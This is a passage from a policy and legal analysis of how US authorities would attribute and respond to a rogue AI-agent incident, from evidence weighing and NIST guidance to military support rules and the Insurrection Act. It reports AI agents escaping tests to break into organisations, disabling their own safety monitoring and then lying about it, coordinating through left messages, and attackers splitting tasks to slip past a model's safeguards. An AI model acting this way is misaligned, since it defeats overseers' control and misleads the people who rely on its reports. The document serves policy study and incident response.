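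Attribution has also become easier in one respect, because an AI developer may have a written record of what the intruder was told to do and how it went about the job. Investigators of ordinary break-ins almost never get such a record.

### What companies have reported

A case from the previous year looked similar in many ways but had the opposite cause. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude and spent about ten days mapping the activity. The people giving the instructions had said they worked for a legitimate security firm and had split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tried to spy on about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases, and that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. It published these findings in November in *Disrupting the first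 reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), but released little of the evidence connecting the group to China, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the company did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. If they had been serious, investigators would have spent those months looking for a human intruder without the records that could have shown them an AI agent was responsible.

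Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. A few days later, the company described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent's explanation of why it acted is therefore weak evidence for investigators trying to attribute an incident, and the logs may also have gaps if the agent has tampered with the monitoring.

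Stan reports that the Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Even without any hacking, an immigration official could take applications from people who do not exist for fraud, or for a foreign service testing the system, until the developer explains where they came from.

Anthropic, Google and Meta also had models escape from tests and break into real organisations or websites over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), and many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. Constantin adds that companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

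### Weighing the evidence in the power-company case

Probabilities make it easier to see how much each piece of evidence should count. Using Bayes' rule, an investigator estimates the probability of each explanation, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The numbers here are invented. "Undirected agent" covers both malfunction and autonomous misbehaviour, because the first question is whether a person was behind the blackout.

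| | State | Criminal | Undirected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of traffic through the rival state's servers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Estimate after the network trace | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Chance of logs showing no instruction to attack | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Estimate after the developer's logs | 13% | 17% | 70% |

For the network trace, the three products are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, which add up to 0.36. Dividing each by that total gives 50%, 33% and 17%. Repeating the process with the developer's logs gives the last row. The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other for any given cause. If a single plan would lead a state both to use its own servers and to disguise its instructions, the chances for the logs would have to reflect that.

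A state attack is the leading explanation before the logs arrive and the least likely of the three afterwards. The foreign servers are three times as likely under a state attack as under an undirected agent, but the clean logs are sixteen times as likely under an undirected agent as under a state attack. The developer therefore holds the deciding evidence, and a president briefed before the developer has searched its records will hear that a rival government is probably the best guess.

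The 0.05 for a state assumes that a hostile instruction would be easy to recognise, but the spies in the Anthropic case disguised theirs as harmless. If a state or a criminal had a 0.3 chance of leaving logs with no visible instruction to attack, the final estimates would be about 39% state, 26% criminal and 35% undirected agent. A state would again be the most likely explanation, but only by a small margin. An investigator would need to see the whole sequence of requests, and preferably have someone outside the company read it too.

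The developer also has a stake in the answer, because if no person directed the agent, suspicion falls on the developer's product and lawsuits may follow. Logs that point to its own model are therefore more believable, and a quick announcement blaming foreign hackers would deserve more scrutiny.

The starting estimates are also debatable. The summer's escapes make an undirected agent more plausible than it would have seemed in 2025. But the best-documented escapes began inside developers' own tests, and the agent in the power-company case was running from a rented account, which suggests a customer was involved.

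### The October 2026 guidance

The federal government's main advice on such incidents is the October document from NIST, NSA and CISA, which calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent that moves money without permission would count. The incident need not involve hacking or harm anyone outside the company.

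Its ten voluntary practices cover five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves are secure.
- **Respond:** collect, keep and analyse evidence, then limit or shut down the activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
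- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The preparation advice is that companies should restrict agents' network access to an approved list where possible, look for places where agents could leave messages or copies of a model, run drills, and agree in advance on how to score an incident's severity. They should also set up a channel for outsiders to report finding an agent on their own systems, which might have helped Hugging Face find the owner sooner.

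The recovery step addresses what went wrong on 4 July, when OpenAI fixed one flaw and agents later escaped through another. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that they caution companies against relying only on other AI systems to monitor their models. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress earlier in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read.

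Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though some practices may apply to businesses that deploy them. An electricity company with someone else's agent in its control systems does none of these things. It depends on a developer it may never have heard of to recognise the incident, keep the evidence and get in touch, all voluntarily.

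The definition is also hard to apply quickly, because nobody can be sure that an incident was uninstructed until they have ruled out an instruction, which may take days. A developer could follow the definition and still defeat its purpose by waiting to classify the event before saving its logs or calling the utility.

### The RAND exercise

Officials under pressure may not wait for the logs. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises on the fictional Los Angeles attack, Smith and colleagues had notetakers record the judgements behind the players' recommendations.

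The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even when that action was itself disruptive. Players in all four sessions also wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any crisis, because dealing with a runaway AI would require China's help.

They asked for tools to trace an agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also recognised that the government would have a limited view of an AI system's behaviour and would need information from the operators of the affected networks.

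The organisers told players the answer after a week of scenario time. The exercises therefore show how much depends on attribution, but they didn't test whether anyone could identify the cause that quickly. Hugging Face's attacker was publicly known within a week of the first reports, but the conditions were favourable. The victim was an AI company that could investigate with an AI model of its choice, the developer came forward, and no government was preparing to retaliate.

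### What can be done before the cause is known

Restoring power, cutting off the agent and warning other utilities make sense under all four explanations. The utility should disconnect the affected control systems from outside networks and run what it can by hand. The cloud provider should copy the contents of the rented machines before wiping anything, and the developer should search for similar behaviour elsewhere. If a person is directing the agent, these steps will alert them, but that is probably worth accepting while 400,000 homes have no power.

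A general shutdown is harder to justify. The RAND players doubted that the United States could carry one out and wanted to know which systems were most at risk so they could disconnect those first. They also worried that emergency measures would harm the economy and daily life.

Other steps depend on the cause. Sanctions, retaliation or a higher military alert require good evidence against a particular state, since accusing the wrong one could turn an accident into a conflict. Arrests require a suspect. A malfunction requires repairing the faulty system, and perhaps a recall if other customers have the same one. If an AI misbehaved on its own, the developer may have to restrict the model everywhere, including for customers who rely on it for essential work, and the government may need the rival state's help to find copies running on servers there.

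An action should require more confidence when a mistake would do more harm. A 17% estimate that an AI is acting on its own is enough reason for the developer to check other copies of it, because the check takes little effort and is easy to stop. The 50% estimate for a state attack is far too low to justify retaliation, which would have an even chance of hitting an innocent government.

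## How the US military supports civilian agencies on request

Restoring power and removing the agent from the control systems can begin before anyone knows the cause, but the utility and CISA may not have enough skilled people to do it. The Defense Department has some, and civilian officials can request their help through Defense Support of Civil Authorities, the procedure also used to send army trucks and helicopters to floods. The lead civilian agency stays in charge of the response.

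The Department of Defense's Directive 3025.18, *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010, amended 2018), sets the general rules. They apply to federal troops, civilian employees, contractors and equipment, and to National Guard members under Title 32 if the defence secretary and the governor agree to use them for this support.

### From request to withdrawal

Military support usually begins when a public body asks for help, although the president or the defence secretary can order it without a request. Private organisations can ask only for help with special events, such as a large sports tournament. An investor-owned electricity company would therefore need CISA, the FBI or its state government to ask on its behalf.

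The request must be in writing, include a promise to repay the department, and go to the office of the department's executive secretary. Officials then judge it against six tests. The last column below is a guess at how a request for cyber specialists would fare in the power-company case.

| Test | Question for officials | Power-company case |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Does the help comply with the law? | Probably, if troops stick to technical work and leave searches and arrests to the police |
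| Lethality | Might troops use lethal force, or face it? | Very unlikely |
| Risk | How safe would the troops be? | Safe at a keyboard, less so in a damaged substation |
| Cost | Who pays, and what does it do to the defence budget? | Modest sums, but someone has to commit to paying |
| Appropriateness | Is helping in the department's interest? | Yes, especially if a military base uses the same grid |
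| Readiness | Would it weaken the department's other main missions? | Possibly, since the same specialists protect military networks |

The directive doesn't set a threshold for passing each test or rank the tests. A request can be lawful, inexpensive and safe but still fail because the people needed to fulfill it have more urgent work.

The defence secretary must approve most military help to police, any help that could involve lethal force, and most responses to chemical, biological or nuclear incidents. An assistant secretary can approve most other requests, including non-lethal help to police that doesn't involve arrests, searches or seizures. An assistant secretary might therefore be able to approve a CISA request for people to clean up a control system, while the FBI might need the defence secretary's approval to have the military examine a suspect's computer.

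The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, finds available units and issues the orders. If several military commands are involved, the defence secretary names one as the "supported" command. That command has primary responsibility for the military's part of the work, and the others supply what it needs, according to *Civil Support* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress. The term is confusing because the supported command is itself supporting a civilian agency.

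The military services are supposed to start billing within 30 days after the month in which they did the work, and to send a final invoice within 90 days of the end of the event. The directive has no general rule for when approved help must stop, so a sensible request would state an end point, such as "until the utility can run its substations without help".

### Who pays

The promise of repayment can rest on either of two laws. Under the Economy Act, one federal agency can buy services from another without a presidential declaration, provided that it couldn't get them more cheaply or conveniently from a contractor. CISA could use this law to borrow military specialists, but it would have to pay for them from its own budget. Many private firms also investigate computer intrusions, so CISA's lawyers might have to explain why the agency wasn't hiring one.

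Under the Stafford Act, the federal government pays for help to states and local governments after the president declares an emergency or a major disaster. A governor normally has to request the declaration and show that the state has activated its response plan and cannot cope alone. FEMA can then assign the Defense Department a task and reimburse it from the federal disaster fund.

Whether an AI or cyber incident qualifies depends on whether the governor requests an emergency declaration or a major disaster declaration. *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022) gives both definitions. An emergency is any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, to protect property and public health and safety, or to avert a catastrophe. This definition does not mention a cause or require physical damage. A major disaster must be a natural catastrophe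 or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion.

The blackout would easily meet the definition of an emergency because it has put hospitals on generators. It would not be a major disaster unless, for example, the agent had overloaded a transformer and started a fire. An AI agent that scrambled hospital records across a state could also justify an emergency declaration, even if it broke no equipment. An agent that copied a million tax returns would be a much weaker case because nobody's life or safety would be at stake.

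Presidents have read these definitions broadly. In 2020 President Trump declared both an emergency and a major disaster in every state over COVID-19, although the definition of a major disaster does not mention disease. But a pandemic is natural, and counting a runaway AI agent as a major disaster would require an even broader reading.

An emergency declaration brings less money than a major disaster declaration. The Stafford Act limits federal spending to $5 million per emergency, though the president can exceed the limit if there is a continuing and immediate risk to life, property, or public health and safety. That amount would pay for many forensic specialists but would not be enough to rebuild a regional power grid.

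### Acting before approval

A local commander does not always have to wait for Washington. Under immediate response authority, military commanders and some civilian defence officials can lend resources they already control, such as the generators on their own base, if:

- a civil authority has asked for help;
- conditions are "imminently serious" and there is no time to get approval from above; and
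- the aim is to save lives, prevent human suffering or limit great property damage within the United States.

The request can be oral, with a written version to follow. The commander cannot delay or refuse help on the grounds that the town is unable to promise repayment. The commander must report the response up the chain of command immediately and should normally meet the military's own needs first. The authority does not let the commander give orders to civilians, so a commander could send generators to a hospital but could not make an internet company disconnect a customer.

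The response ends when a superior stops it or when the need has passed, for instance because civilian agencies have arrived with enough resources. The official who ordered the response must review whether it is still necessary as soon as practicable, and no later than 72 hours after receiving the request. The response can continue if it is still necessary.

Davis and Biller call this the most common kind of request for assistance, but say it should be a last resort. It is well suited to the physical effects of a blackout. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that defence personnel supplied food, water, fuel, power and medical help after Hurricane Maria and during wildfires in California. These were large operations, well beyond what a local commander could provide.

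### The cyber version

Unlike a generator, a cyber team lent by the military would see a company's private data, and its mistakes in a control system could make the blackout worse. In June 2017 the Defense Department issued an interim policy with additional rules for such help, which it calls Defense Support to Cyber Incident Response.

The six tests still apply, but officials give extra weight to the effect on the military's networks. Davis and Biller explain that the department will consider a request only if it comes with two documents. In one, the organisation receiving help acknowledges that federal support may include military support, provided through the civilian lead agency. In the other, it gives the department access to the relevant systems and information. The team can then work on site, remotely or both.

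The policy also limits who can request an immediate response. For a cyber incident outside the military's networks, only the agencies leading the threat response or the asset response, in practice the FBI and CISA, can ask the military to help before it has higher approval. A mayor could phone the nearest base for generators but could not get its cyber team that way.

This restriction makes sense because CISA and the FBI can see whether other utilities are in trouble, while a base commander might send the only available team to the first mayor who called. But it adds a step in the hours when CISA, already short of staff, is likely to be busiest.

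It is unclear whether the 2017 policy is still in force. Davis and Biller say it was due to expire in June 2021 and that the department was converting it into a permanent document. The department often extends such memoranda, so the policy may have lasted longer. For example, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* lists a February 2024 memorandum on cybersecurity for cloud services that, after two amendments, now runs until February 2028. Officials planning for an AI emergency should check which cyber rules apply now, especially who can request an immediate response.

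### Northern Command or Cyber Command

Northern Command, which is responsible for military operations in most of North America, is the clear choice for supported command after a hurricane because it has the people and plans to respond. In 2016, however, GAO found that the Defense Department's guidance was inconsistent about which command would fill that role in a cyber incident.

Northern Command's plan for civil support, which the defence secretary had approved, gave it the job of overseeing that support even when the incident involved computer networks. But a 2010 agreement with Homeland Security sent requests for cybersecurity help to Cyber Command, and a senior defence official told Congress in 2015 that Cyber Command would oversee the support. Pacific Command expected to oversee support in Hawaii and the Pacific territories.

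In the 2015 Cyber Guard exercise, the officer with authority over both federal troops and the National Guard had no tactical control of the units that reported to Cyber Command. Northern Command officials told GAO that, as a result, those units could not participate fully in the exercise or log on to the network of the private organisation they were supposed to help.

No real emergency had tested the arrangements. Northern Command officials said the department had never received a request from a lead agency for help with a cyber incident. Cyber Command's deputy commander, General James McLaughlin, was fairly relaxed about the audit. "I think we know how to do it," he said, according to Defense One's *DOD says it's prepared to support civilian response to a cyberattack* (2016), and staff from the two commands had recently met in Colorado to work out the details.

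The department issued the 2017 policy, added cyber incidents to its standing order for civil support in 2019, and drafted an instruction on officers who command federal and Guard forces together. GAO then closed its recommendation but did not record which command would lead.

In 2018 Cyber Command, previously part of another command, became a full combatant command with the same rank as Northern Command. Requests no longer have to pass through an extra headquarters, but only the defence secretary or the president can settle a dispute between the two commands. In the power-company case, Northern Command would be the natural choice to provide generators and transport, and Cyber Command to work on the network. The secretary could put one command in charge of both jobs, or assign each to a different command and risk repeating the trouble in the exercise.

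Congress was also arguing with the Defense Department about how active the military should be in responding to cyber incidents. In October 2017 Senator John McCain criticised the department's principal cyber adviser for favouring a hands-off role, C4ISRNET reported. In July 2018 General Paul Nakasone, the new head of Cyber Command, said Homeland Security was responsible for defending critical infrastructure and his command was a partner that could help if asked.

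### The 2018 agreement with Homeland Security

In October 2018 the secretaries of defence and homeland security signed an agreement meant to make that partnership work. It covered sharing intelligence and warnings, protecting civilian services that the military relies on, planning together, preparing for a catastrophic cyber incident, working with state and local governments, and defending federal networks. A joint steering group had 30 days to approve a charter and begin overseeing an implementation plan with deadlines.

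The group approved the charter in November but never wrote the plan, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of the Memorandums* (2021). The group's leaders said they saw the agreement as a way to encourage contact between the departments and identify common interests, and had never intended it to work like a contract.

The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, thought this left too much to personal relationships. If the steering group's leaders fell out or left, Homeland Security might get too little help or get it late. The deputy defence secretary agreed to write plans where they would not duplicate other work. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed, arguing that another set of plans could confuse people about their roles. The Joint Staff already had a project plan covering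 five of the six areas. The inspector general considered the recommendations resolved by the two responses but kept them open until auditors could verify the work.

The Joint Staff's argument was reasonable, since a plan doesn't help if nobody uses it in an emergency. But officials could not show the auditors that they had agreed who would do what, and those roles are hard to work out during a blackout.

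The departments had made some practical progress by then. The Defense Department approved a Homeland Security request for help with cyber incidents during the 2018 elections, so the procedure had been tried. The two departments also practised together in the Cyber Guard exercises in 2016 and 2017. A 2018 law let the Defense Department lend Homeland Security up to 50 people. This could help a good deal in an emergency, because someone already working at CISA can explain what the military has available before anyone drafts a formal request.

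### What the military could add in the power-company case

The military could probably help most by providing people who can investigate the utility's network. Defence officials told GAO that the department could help analyse malicious software, examine storage devices, look for weaknesses, assess the effects of an incident and suggest ways to limit the damage. These skills would help CISA find out how the agent entered and whether it had left a way back in. The department's Cyber Crime Center can also do forensic work for other agencies under separate authority, which might be quicker than a full request for civil support.

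The military could also provide secure, isolated computers on which investigators could run a copy of the agent without letting it reach the internet. This would be most useful if the agent used an open-weight model. If the model is proprietary, the developer already has the weights and suitable hardware, and might reasonably prefer to run the tests itself with government staff watching.

Staff who can test AI models are harder to borrow. The help that officials described to GAO in 2016 was all for ordinary cyber incidents, not for working out why a model had acted as it did. The NSA now has people who test models for hacking ability, but it is a defence intelligence agency, and Directive 3025.18 does not cover help from those agencies. Because they work with civilian agencies under other rules, CISA might need to make one request for network specialists and another for model testers.

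Military teams would also be unfamiliar with how this utility had set up its control systems, and an engineer who has worked there for ten years might spot a dangerous command faster than a visiting expert. They would have neither the developer's logs nor any power to demand them. The department does not usually create, train or equip forces specifically for civil support, so what it can lend depends on what its other missions leave free. In 2016 Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, said the department was "not resourced or tasked to defend every single computer in the U.S.", according to Nextgov's *How should the Pentagon confront civil cyber emergencies?* (2016). If the agent were spreading, military bases would need the same specialists at the same time.

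### Where the hours would go

The first delay would probably come before CISA asked the Pentagon for help. CISA would have to find that its own staff and the utility's contractors were not enough, which might take most of a morning. Then it would need the utility's written permission for military access. A company lawyer seeing that document for the first time during a blackout would want to know what the military team could copy, who would keep the copies, and who would be liable if a military technician tripped a breaker. The cloud provider might also have to sign, because it owns the machines the agent is renting.

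The review comes next, and its readiness test could be slow if commanders were still checking their own networks for the agent. Choosing between Northern Command and Cyber Command could take longer still. Once a team had its orders, it would need to travel or set up a remote connection, get accounts on the utility's network and learn enough about the equipment to avoid doing harm. If each of these stages took three or four hours, the team would start useful work about a day after the outage began.

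Immediate response authority could remove the wait for approval if CISA or the FBI made the request, since a blackout that threatens hospital patients is a strong case for using it. It is less clear that help could start before the utility gives permission. The easiest time to save is therefore the time lawyers spend on the wording of that permission. Utilities could agree on it with CISA in advance and keep the form ready to sign. CISA could also keep a draft request that is complete except for the company's name and the kind of help it needs.

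## Legal limits on using US troops at home

A military team with signed permission and valid orders can help the power company's engineers clean up a control system, but its soldiers would probably be breaking the law if they searched a suspect's home for the FBI. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 sets the main limit on using troops this way, and the Insurrection Act gives the president the main exception.

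### What the Posse Comitatus Act forbids

"Posse comitatus" is Latin for "the power of the county" and once meant the people a sheriff could call on to help keep order. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to willfully use any part of the armed forces it names "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws", unless the use is "expressly authorized by the Constitution or Act of Congress".

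The Posse Comitatus Act originally named only the Army. It now also covers the Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, according to *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement* (Nunn, 2024), a report for the Brennan Center, a law institute that wants tighter limits. The Act therefore applies to service members at Cyber Command. Defense Department rules extend its restrictions to civilian employees under a military officer's direct command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*. The Coast Guard is exempt because Congress gave it police powers, and the Act covers National Guard members only when they are in federal service.

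Prosecutors have used the Posse Comitatus Act only a couple of times, and courts rarely throw out evidence when defendants claim that the military broke it. The Congressional Research Service says the Act works mostly because the armed forces choose to obey it.

### Telling enforcement from help

The courts' tests come from the aftermath of a 1973 protest at Wounded Knee, on a Native American reservation in South Dakota, where the military helped federal officers. Judges find a violation if:

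- civilian officers made "direct active use" of military investigators;
- the military's involvement "pervaded" the civilian officers' work; or
- troops exercised power over people that was regulatory, proscriptive or compulsory, meaning that they controlled, forbade or forced what people did.

Nunn found that courts applying these tests almost always decide that nobody broke the law, even when military personnel worked undercover for the police. An exception was United States v. Dreyer (2015), in which a Navy investigator had searched for computers across Washington state that were sharing child abuse images, and had passed what he found about a civilian to the police. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this broke the restrictions on military policing, but it let prosecutors use the evidence.

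The Defense Department's guidelines define law enforcement more broadly than most of the court rulings do, counting arrests, searches, threats of force, evidence collection, crowd control and checkpoints. However, they let military personnel operate equipment such as surveillance drones in support of police.

Troops may also act mainly for a military purpose even if the action happens to help the police. Courts apply this rule readily on military bases and inconsistently elsewhere. In the power-company case, Cyber Command could argue that a nearby base uses the same grid. Some judges might accept that, but others have required a clear and specific military connection. Supplying a base may not meet that standard, because most utilities supply some military site.

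### Help that Congress has authorised

Sections 271 to 284 of Title 10 let the military help police without taking over their work. It can share information gathered during its own operations, lend equipment and facilities, train officers to use the equipment, give expert advice, and supply people to run and maintain what it lends. As with other military support, military readiness takes priority and the recipient normally pays. Section 275 requires the defence secretary to issue rules that bar troops from making arrests, searches or seizures on civilian officers' behalf.

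Nunn counts 26 statutes that expressly allow the military to execute the law in certain circumstances. Some cover emergencies that an AI system could plausibly help to cause.

Section 831 of the federal criminal code, which covers crimes involving nuclear materials, lets the attorney general ask the defence secretary for help. Both must agree that there is an emergency, meaning that the threat is serious, civilian police cannot handle it, and enforcement would suffer badly without the military. Defense Department personnel may then make arrests and carry out searches and seizures.

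Section 282 of Title 10, which covers chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, is narrower. The two officials must again agree that an emergency exists, and the military must have skills that civilians cannot readily supply. Military specialists can monitor, contain, disable or dispose of the weapon. They can make arrests or take part directly in searches for evidence only in limited circumstances, chiefly when protecting human life requires immediate action that civilian police cannot take.

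Suppose someone used an AI model to design a pathogen and then grew it in a rented laboratory. Military specialists could make the laboratory safe under section 282. It is much less clear that they could enter the AI developer's offices and take the user's chat logs. The logs are evidence of a crime but not part of the weapon, and the FBI can get a warrant for them. The argument for military involvement would be stronger if the logs might show where a second batch was and no FBI agent could reach them in time.

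### The routes in the Insurrection Act

The Insurrection Act is a group of statutes, the oldest from the 1790s, that let the president use federal troops or the National Guard at home. It has three main routes:

- **Section 251:** a state asks for help against an insurrection. The request comes from its legislature, or from the governor if the legislature cannot meet.
- **Section 252:** the president considers that "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages, or rebellion" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
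- **Section 253:** an "insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination, or conspiracy" deprives people of constitutional rights that their state cannot or will not protect, or obstructs federal law. "Domestic violence" here means serious unrest within a state.

The president needs the state's consent only under section 251 of the Insurrection Act. Once a president properly invokes the Act, troops can do police work that the Posse Comitatus Act would otherwise forbid, though the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches still applies to them.

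Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, calls the law vague and says it gives the president broad but not unlimited power. The part of section 253 on obstructing federal law is especially broad because it does not say how serious the obstruction must be. Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, use the Act's drafting history to argue that the Act limits the president substantially.

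President George H. W. Bush invoked the Act in 1992 during riots in Los Angeles. President Trump did not use it for the 2025 deployments, and he does not appear to have used it in 2026 either.

### Los Angeles

In June 2025, immigration raids in Los Angeles led to protests, some violent. Trump called the California National Guard into federal service over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections, and the force in the city eventually included 4,000 Guard members and about 700 Marines. Trump relied on section 12406 of Title 10, which lets a president call up the Guard if there is a foreign invasion, a rebellion, or a danger of either. It also applies if the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

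Newsom and the state sued over both the call-up and what the troops did. After a three-day trial on the troops' conduct, Judge Charles Breyer ruled in *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using troops to set up perimeters, block traffic and control crowds.

The trial showed how easily a legal limit can be weakened in practice. Training slides for the troops listed 12 forbidden police functions, but officers then told the troops orally that a "constitutional exception" allowed four of them: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. An Army representative also coached federal agencies by email to write "protection" instead of "security" in their requests, and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance".

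A cyber request would be even easier to reword, because "network protection" could mean deleting a malicious program from one machine or reading the traffic of every customer who shares a server. If CISA asks for military help, it should describe what the team will do, machine by machine if possible.

The government argued that section 12406 was itself an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. Breyer said he knew of nobody except the government's lawyers who had made that argument, and he thought it would leave the Act with little effect. The Ninth Circuit paused his order, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can't Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says*. In its *Brief for appellants* (2025), the government repeated its section 12406 argument and added that California had no right to sue under the Act. That appeal appears to be undecided.

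### Chicago and the meaning of "regular forces"

The dispute over the call-up reached the Supreme Court in a case from Illinois. Trump wanted to use hundreds of Guard members in Chicago to help immigration officers, and a judge blocked the plan on 9 October 2025. On 23 December the justices voted 6-3 to leave that ruling in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025).

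The case depended on the meaning of "regular forces" in section 12406. The court said the phrase "likely refers to the regular forces of the United States military", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025). If it meant civilian officers instead, the president could call up the Guard whenever immigration agents needed more help.

On that reading, the president must be unable to execute the laws even with the professional military. The court reasoned that this condition probably applies only where the military could lawfully execute the laws. Because the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military from doing so, the president first needs an exception, and Trump had not invoked one, as Richardson (2025) reports in *Supreme Court Won't Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois*.

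The order is important but tentative, because the court decided only whether to lift the judge's block while the lawsuit continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on a narrower ground, that the president had not made the necessary finding about the regular forces. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that legal scholars see two options left for the president. He could invoke the Insurrection Act, or send active-duty troops and claim a power that comes directly from the Constitution, but the court's reasoning creates new obstacles to both.

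### What happened in 2026

Trump withdrew the Guard from Chicago and Los Angeles after the Supreme Court's order, but said the troops might return in a "much different and stronger form". On 23 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that he had probably called up the California Guard illegally. The judges were split, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, notes that the decision had little immediate effect because the troops had left months earlier, but welcomes its narrow definition of "rebellion".

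Guard members remain in Washington, DC, where the law is different. The president always commands the city's own Guard, and the Justice Department has long maintained that it can operate without being in federal service, so the Posse Comitatus Act does not bind it. No court had ruled on this position when Nunn wrote in 2024, and the city's attorney general has since sued over the deployment. Parks (2026) reports in *Hegseth expands National Guard patrols in DC with military vehicles and boats* that in November the defence secretary approved another 60 vehicles for the patrols.

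### Who decides, and how far courts check

The president decides whether the Insurrection Act's conditions are met. Under a 1792 law, by contrast, he could call out the militia against people obstructing federal law only after a judge had notified him of the obstruction. Congress dropped that requirement a few years later, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Courts have usually been reluctant to second-guess such decisions. In Martin v. Mott (1827), a case about a New York farmer who had refused to serve in the War of 1812, the Supreme Court left it to the president to judge whether the country faced an emergency. The Ninth Circuit relied heavily on that case in June 2025 when it let Trump keep control of the California Guard, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit allows Trump to keep control of National Guard in LA*. But the court said judges could still check whether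 he had acted in good faith and had a "colorable", or at least plausible, basis.

Breyer complained that almost any problem could pass this test. A president could cite figures on tax avoidance, sincerely say he was unable to enforce the tax laws, and call up the Guard. But Trump lost under a similar standard in October 2026. The court called its approach "highly deferential" but still decided that his claim of a rebellion was not colorable, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), a release from the governor's office.

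These rulings concern section 12406, and judges might treat the Insurrection Act differently. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, thinks the Ninth Circuit reached the right result but misread the history, which he says weighs against deference. According to EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026), he believes courts should give the president broad leeway under only one of the Act's four triggers (counting the two halves of section 253 separately). Nunn wrote in 2024 that courts would probably not review a president's use of the Act at all. That looks less likely now, but nobody has tested it.

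Court review may also come too late to affect an emergency such as a blackout, which would probably be over before the courts settled the case. Breyer first ordered Trump to return the Guard to Newsom five days after the call-up, but the Ninth Circuit put that order on hold within hours and did not rule against the president for another 16 months.

### Whether an AI system could cause an insurrection

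The Insurrection Act mostly describes things that people do, such as rebellions, assemblages (crowds) and conspiracies. A conspiracy needs people who agree on a plan, and American law does not treat software as a person who can agree to commit a crime. The agents that attacked Hugging Face therefore could not have formed a conspiracy among themselves, although the way they coordinated by leaving messages for one another looks a little like one. If a criminal gang or a foreign service directed the agent in the power-company case, the people behind it could have formed a conspiracy.

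The phrase "unlawful obstructions" in section 252 comes closest to covering an AI acting on its own. A government lawyer could argue that an obstruction need not be a person, and that breaking into a utility is unlawful whoever or whatever does it. An opponent could answer that the other words in the list all describe groups of people, and that judges often interpret a general word by the words around it. Both arguments are plausible, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

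The president would also have to consider it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. That judgment would be hard to defend in the power-company case, where a judge can still sign a warrant for the cloud account and the FBI can still serve it. It would be much easier to defend if the agent had disabled the computers of courts and federal police in several states.

The Act also requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the "insurgents" to disperse and go home. The president could address the proclamation to anyone running copies of an AI agent, but the agent itself has no home, which suggests that Congress was thinking of people.

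If a foreign state was responsible, the president might instead call the attack an "invasion" under section 12406. That would also be a strained reading if the intrusion brought no foreign troops onto American soil. Even if a court accepted that reading, the section only lets the president call the Guard into federal service, and under Breyer's reasoning the Posse Comitatus Act would still apply to those troops.

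### Five acts in the power-company case

The table assumes that the troops are in federal service and that the president has not invoked the Insurrection Act.

| Act by the military | Probable answer | Settled or argued |
|---|---|---|
| Advising the company | Lawful | Settled |
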